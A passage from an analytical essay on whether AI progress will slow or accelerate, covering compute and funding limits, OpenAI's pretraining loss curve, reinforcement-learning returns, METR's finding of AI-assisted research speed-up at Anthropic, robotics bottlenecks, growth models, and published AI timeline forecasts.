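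Money runs short at about the same time. Suppose companies spend $500 billion a year on AI hardware and the price of computing falls by 30% a year. To keep buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year, they would have to spend 75% more each year. After four years they would be spending $4.7 trillion a year, about 4% of the world's economic output. That isn't impossible, but companies would need to earn a great deal from AI by then to justify it.

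Text is likely to become scarce first, perhaps in 2027, but electricity and money seem more likely to slow scaling noticeably, probably between 2028 and the early 2030s. In the worked example, if computing power stopped growing, yearly progress would fall from 8.8 points to 4.8.

### Pretraining stalled, then sped up

In November 2026 OpenAI published rare evidence about how much pretraining still contributes. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of data from the company's own code, which they hadn't trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%.

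Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index rose from 126 to about 155. Most of that gain must have come from something other than lower loss, mainly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This doesn't prove that larger pretraining runs had stopped lowering the loss, because a developer can use better methods to train a cheaper model with the same loss.

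The loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the loss was about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics one after another. That corresponds to a probability of 47% per token. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI's help with research.

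Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining hasn't plateaued. They do show that for OpenAI, but an outsider who saw the same curve at the end of 2025, soon after Sutskever declared the age of scaling over, could easily have concluded the opposite. That conclusion would have rested on nearly three years of evidence and been proved wrong within months.

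The curve still can't tell us the return on each unit of computing power, partly because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. The uncertainty is large. Suppose that the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to ordinary text also apply to code. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take the equivalent of:

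- 3 times the computing power if the lowest achievable loss is zero
- 19 times if it is 0.5
- 74 times if it is 0.6

The word "equivalent" matters because better methods could supply part of the increase. OpenAI's figures also cover only code, and newer models may have trained on code that resembles the test set. We could check whether the acceleration is general if other developers published their models' loss on a shared set of ordinary text.

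### The price of reinforcement learning

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, it published charts showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power, whether that power was used for reinforcement learning or for reasoning at the time of use. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that the charts were less encouraging than they looked. By his reading, a tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning helped only about as much as a threefold increase for reasoning.

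Ord argued that developers had been able to scale up reinforcement learning with little extra computing power only because it started from almost nothing. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of computing power on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by 100 raises the total from 101 to 200, slightly less than double. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total to 10,100, about 50 times as much, for the same gain in ability. He thought that by late 2025 developers had already used up most of the increases that add little to the total.

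Customers pay for longer reasoning every time they use a model, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over a billion users. A model that reasons for ten times as long costs about ten times as much to run on every question.

Khatri and colleagues (2025) measured the returns to reinforcement learning more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve:

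R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (K/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, C is the computing power used for it, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. K is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 90% of the gain at 9 times K and 99% at 99 times K, so more of the same training beyond that can add at most 1% of the possible gain.

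The plateau is real, but it applies only to one training method and one collection of problems. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. A developer that reaches the ceiling can therefore look for a better method, harder problems or a stronger pretrained model.

Ord's argument implied that progress would slow once reinforcement learning made up a large share of training costs. Progress hasn't slowed so far, and the November record was above Epoch's trend. That doesn't refute him, because pretraining began to improve quickly just when he would have expected reinforcement learning to become expensive. Developers may have moved their effort to whichever input offered the better return.

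ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that the value of longer reasoning depends heavily on other parts of the system. Under standard conditions, where the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7% and reduced the total cost from about $38,000 to $26,000. When the surrounding software preserved the model's earlier reasoning, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none", so preserving that reasoning helped more than raising the reasoning setting.

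### Does this count as scaling?

Much of the dispute about scale depends on how people classify these gains. A larger pretraining run is clearly scaling, because the basic method stays the same. Introducing reasoning models in 2024 was a change of method for language models, not scaling, even though reinforcement learning is decades old. Once the method worked, spending a hundred times as much on it was scaling again.

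Someone who said in 2023 that pretraining alone would not be enough can point to the three years in which OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved. An optimist can reply that developers got past the problem with a known technique and a lot of computing power. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether developers will find the next change of method as readily as the last one. Scaling laws can't be used to predict this, because each describes only one method.

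Small systems offer some evidence that ideas matter as well as scale. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second-generation ARC puzzles. The previous year's winning score, on the private leaderboard, was 24.03%. The two leaderboards aren't directly comparable, but a model that small would have been far behind if size were all that mattered.

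Forecasts depend more on what kind of change is needed than on what it is called. Adding a memory system to an existing model takes ordinary engineering, and companies can plan for it. Sutton thinks it is essential that a model can keep learning from each user without forgetting, and finding a way to do that might take one year or fifteen. Someone who expects steady progress is assuming that ordinary engineering will be enough to overcome the next few obstacles.

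### What a real plateau would look like

Flat scores are evidence of a plateau only on tests where models still have plenty of room to improve. FrontierMath scores will stay flat from now on because models have solved nearly all of the problems. In early 2027, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth set of puzzles that require new ideas. If models scored 10% on these puzzles and stayed there through several larger generations, that would be far more informative than any further results from the older tests.

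A few months without a new record wouldn't show that returns are falling either. If no model beat 174 on Epoch's index, the record would stay above the trend line until about April 2027 and wouldn't fall below the 90% interval until about August. OpenAI's pretraining curve suggests that an even longer wait is needed before drawing conclusions from one company's results.

The meaning of a slowdown would also depend on whether the inputs were still growing. If an electricity shortage stopped the growth of computing power and progress slowed by about half, this would fit the worked example and would not show that the methods are at fault. If the critics' stronger claim is right and the methods lack something, ability will level off even while resources keep increasing. The best evidence for this claim would be if several developers each used ten times as much computing power, in both pretraining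 and reinforcement learning, got almost no improvement on new tests, and could not raise the scores by changing their methods. No results published by early December 2026 look like this.

None of these measures can show whether physical skill is improving or has plateaued. The equivalent evidence would be robots' failure rates on a fixed set of real tasks with tight tolerances, measured across several generations of models and published with the amount of training data used for each. No robotics company has yet released such a series.

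## Can transformative AI arrive before these problems are solved?

Robots' poor fine motor control and AI's patchy understanding of cause and effect may hold AI back less than they seem to. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so AI might automate it without robots. Faster research could then produce dexterous robots and better causal learning, and until it did, people could do the manual work under AI direction. Many growth economists reply that the work AI can't yet do would hold back the economy in the meantime and slow much of the research too.

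### AI that improves AI

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published some of the fullest versions of the optimistic view. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which its authors call a rough research note, describes two feedback loops. In an "intelligence explosion", AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In an "industrial explosion", robots and factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial loop to start later and to be slower at first.

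The software loop doesn't require fine motor control, but it could still slow to a stop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out two conditions for it to sustain itself. AI has to keep becoming capable of more of the research, or people eventually become the limiting factor. It also has to keep getting cheaper to run, because otherwise the number of AI systems doing research stays fixed. Both conditions depend on how much progress a given amount of extra research produces.

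Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let r be the number of times its efficiency doubles when the total research done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before.

- If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress explodes.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and progress slows down.

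So a fairly small difference in r separates an explosion from a slowdown, and estimates of r are rough.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

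According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI's help with research, though with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

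Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the evidence would show competitors how to go faster. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Other measures give very different numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because it came from quick polls and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's Thomas Kwa used a less subjective measure, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code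 a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that this implies each researcher's output had more than doubled. His argument assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

An acceleration of this size came sooner than many forecasters had expected. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. One company's test scores are a different measure, and their rate of improvement nearly doubled rather than tripled, but it did so three years before the 2029 deadline.

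METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or the computing power needed for training and experiments would be major limits on progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But none of the limits METR considered involves handling objects, so its findings are very little evidence about how fast robots will improve, though they are good evidence that AI is speeding up software research.

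### From faster software to better robots

Robotics research involves a lot of waiting for robots to carry out physical tasks. Suppose a project spends 40% of its time on programming and analysis, and 60% on recording demonstrations and running trials. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, the project takes 64% as long as before, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would run only about 1.7 times as fast.

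A laboratory can get around this by running more robots at once or by moving trials into a simulator. Google DeepMind has already used its Gemini 4 Argon model to build simulations for training robots. If a general model can create varied rooms, objects and tasks on request, engineers no longer have to build each one by hand. Robots seem to need this variety more than anything else to cope with unfamiliar places.

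It is less clear that AI-built simulations help with precision. A model can write a simulated kitchen, but it has no measurement of the friction between a particular fingertip and a particular shoelace. AI might do better by fitting a simulator to recordings of real contact, which would make this a measurement problem. A useful test would train one robot in AI-built simulations and another in hand-built ones, then compare how often each fits a real peg into a tight hole.

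Causal learning could hold back some fields much longer than others. An AI researcher can change one setting, train a small model again and see what happens, so experiments are quick and easy. GPT-6 Astra usually failed to repair a simulated system with two independent causes, but it had only 15 experiments. With 15,000, a much less skilful investigator might succeed. In medicine, a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however quickly AI analyses the results. AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail, but each trial would take just as long.

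### People as the hands

The first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe doesn't require dexterous robots, because AI directs human workers instead. For example, an AI could watch through an electrician's camera and tell her which wire to connect next. This would help most in jobs that are difficult because of the knowledge they require. An inexperienced electrician could perhaps do an expert's work, but a warehouse worker who already knows where everything goes would gain much less.

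In the second stage, AI-directed robots replace human workers in fully autonomous factories, and the third stage is nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar think the amount of physical labour could ultimately double in days. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss weekly doublings and the natural resources that might limit them. They argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because a factory that can build a complete copy of itself can keep growing without new discoveries, whereas software improves only if researchers keep finding ideas.

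Growth of this kind can make up for a late start. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, which is ten years if each doubling takes a year and ten weeks if each takes a week.

AI-directed human labour could start an industrial boom before anyone solves dexterity, but the boom would run out of human workers unless robots became dexterous along the way. If people still had to do a twentieth of the physical work because robots couldn't manage the fiddly parts, robots could multiply the total amount of work by at most 20, since every extra hour of robot work would need some human work to go with it. If the total doubled every year, it would reach that ceiling in just over four years.

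### What growth models assume about physical work

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work while everything else stayed the same. The economy would grow to

(1/(1 − c))^(e/(1 − e))

times its original size, where c is the share of GDP that goes to cognitive work and e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With c at one third and e at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth.

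They get one third by assuming that half of the two-thirds of GDP paid to workers is for cognitive work. They don't measure this share, but other evidence suggests it is about right. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. Taking 46% of two-thirds gives about 31% of GDP. The other 54% of wages went to jobs that need someone on site, though not all of these need skilled hands. A nurse, for example, also spends much of the day reading records and making decisions.

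Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that office workers replaced by AI will take physical jobs. If they all did, and were as productive as the people already in those jobs, the amount of physical labour would double, assuming the other two-thirds of GDP is split equally between physical labour and capital.

| Elasticity between tasks | Replaced workers stay idle | Replaced workers take physical jobs |
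|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times the original output | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |

At an elasticity of 0.3, moving the workers more than doubles the gain. But further improvements in physical labour would add little, because machines and buildings would then be the scarce input. Until the economy built more of them, output couldn't rise above 1.6 times its original level.

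These are also one-off gains. A 50% rise spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, and then growth would fall back. In the most extreme scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues, cognitive work alone raises growth to 15% a year by 2030. An economy growing that fast would match Jones and Tonetti's entire gain in about 14 months, so the two papers must differ greatly on how far cheap cognitive work can make up for scarce physical work.

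In their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti rank all tasks, including physical ones, on a single scale of how good machines are at them compared with people. They use Moravec's paradox to argue that automation reaches the tasks people find easy, such as those needing dexterity, relatively late. They consider three possibilities: that machines eventually do everything, that people always do about 3% of tasks, and that the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If automation continues at its historical pace, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. In the main version, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been without acceleration.

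Jones and Tonetti also work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and never learn the rest. With their elasticity, output rises about 3.6-fold, then grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining 5%, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. The economy would be far richer than today's but would grow more slowly in the long run, so this AI wouldn't be transformative by a definition based on long-run growth.

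Forethought would object most strongly to how this model treats research. In the model, ideas come from the same mix of tasks as all other output, so AI can't automate research before it automates the rest of the economy. That is reasonable for research as a whole, which includes laboratory work and clinical trials, but not for AI research. The historical numbers are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how much work machines had taken over in each period. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

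Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model takes nearly the opposite approach by tying automation to computing power. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of tasks as developers train and run larger systems. Physical tasks face no separate obstacle, and growth can become explosive once computing power is high enough. GATE's faster scenarios are therefore less plausible if more computing power won't give robots skilful hands.

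*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), unlike GATE, assumes that at least one essential physical task is a bottleneck. If automating such a task has an infinite cost, human labour is still needed even with unlimited computing power. This is correct, but it doesn't establish whether any real task has an infinite cost. The studies of robot precision found steeply rising costs and a possible limit, which moved when researchers changed the camera or the demonstrations. That looks more like a large finite cost than an infinite one.

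In other models, the bottleneck shrinks as the economy grows. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data allow capital, including robots, to take over more tasks. More data or more capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they can make output grow without limit in a finite time, even if machines and workers start out as complements. This is Goldberg's plan for robots that collect their own data as they work, applied to a whole economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a similar result by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

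Perfect robot hands might not be enough either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the ultimate weak link is people checking AI's work. If AI did 99% of the work but people had to check the results, the checking would limit growth. That bottleneck is partly a choice, since a company or government could check less and accept more risk.

### The economy so far

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers evidently find the products useful. Yet Todd saw no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, whereas Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation already starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the long-run US rate.

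Economists' predictions for the next decade vary widely but are mostly modest. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate that it will add 0.7. Over ten years, these would raise productivity by about 1% and 7% respectively. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also concludes from Jones's work that the effects will be modest, while accepting that AI itself will keep improving very fast.

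The lack of a visible effect on GDP is weak evidence against an explosion, because both sides would expect any effect to be hard to see at this stage. Software, where AI has advanced furthest, is only about 2% of US GDP. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, even infinite productivity in software would raise total output by 2% or less at elasticities of substitution up to a half. Productivity in construction and manufacturing would be a better early sign. If AI-directed labour works as Forethought expects, output per worker in those sectors should start to rise well before robots can do the work alone.

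### Forecasts of different things

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often seem to conflict because they refer to different achievements, and many leave out physical work. The threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert expected AI to reach this threshold in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

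Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Taking the medians together, experts gave it about a 40% chance by 2050. The forecasts are also for when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after it does. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before much of the year's progress in mathematics and before METR's report on Anthropic.

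The AI Futures Project forecasts a much narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The group shortened its timelines slightly in its later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's *Notes* include Kwa's simple model for predicting when AI will do 99% of AI research.

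| Milestone | Are capable robots required? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies value AI coding above all their software engineers (AI Futures Project) | No | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| AI does 99% of AI research (METR) | No | Around 2032 |
| AI outperforms top professionals in mainly non-physical jobs (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
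| AI does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | Yes | 0.4% chance by 2043, 41% by 2100 |

The four forecasts are compatible. Quoting 2050 as the experts' date for transformative AI would be a mistake, because AI could meet that definition without being able to pick up a screwdriver, and could also greatly change the economy before meeting it.

The same survey suggests that many experts expect transformative AI to arrive before these problems are solved. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will match or exceed that of agriculture, which is close to Karnofsky's original definition of transformative AI. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance that AI will match professionals at non-physical work by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, and some experts may have answered inconsistently. But taken at face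 value, their answers imply that AI is more likely to transform the world by 2040 than to match professionals at non-physical work by then, let alone physical work.
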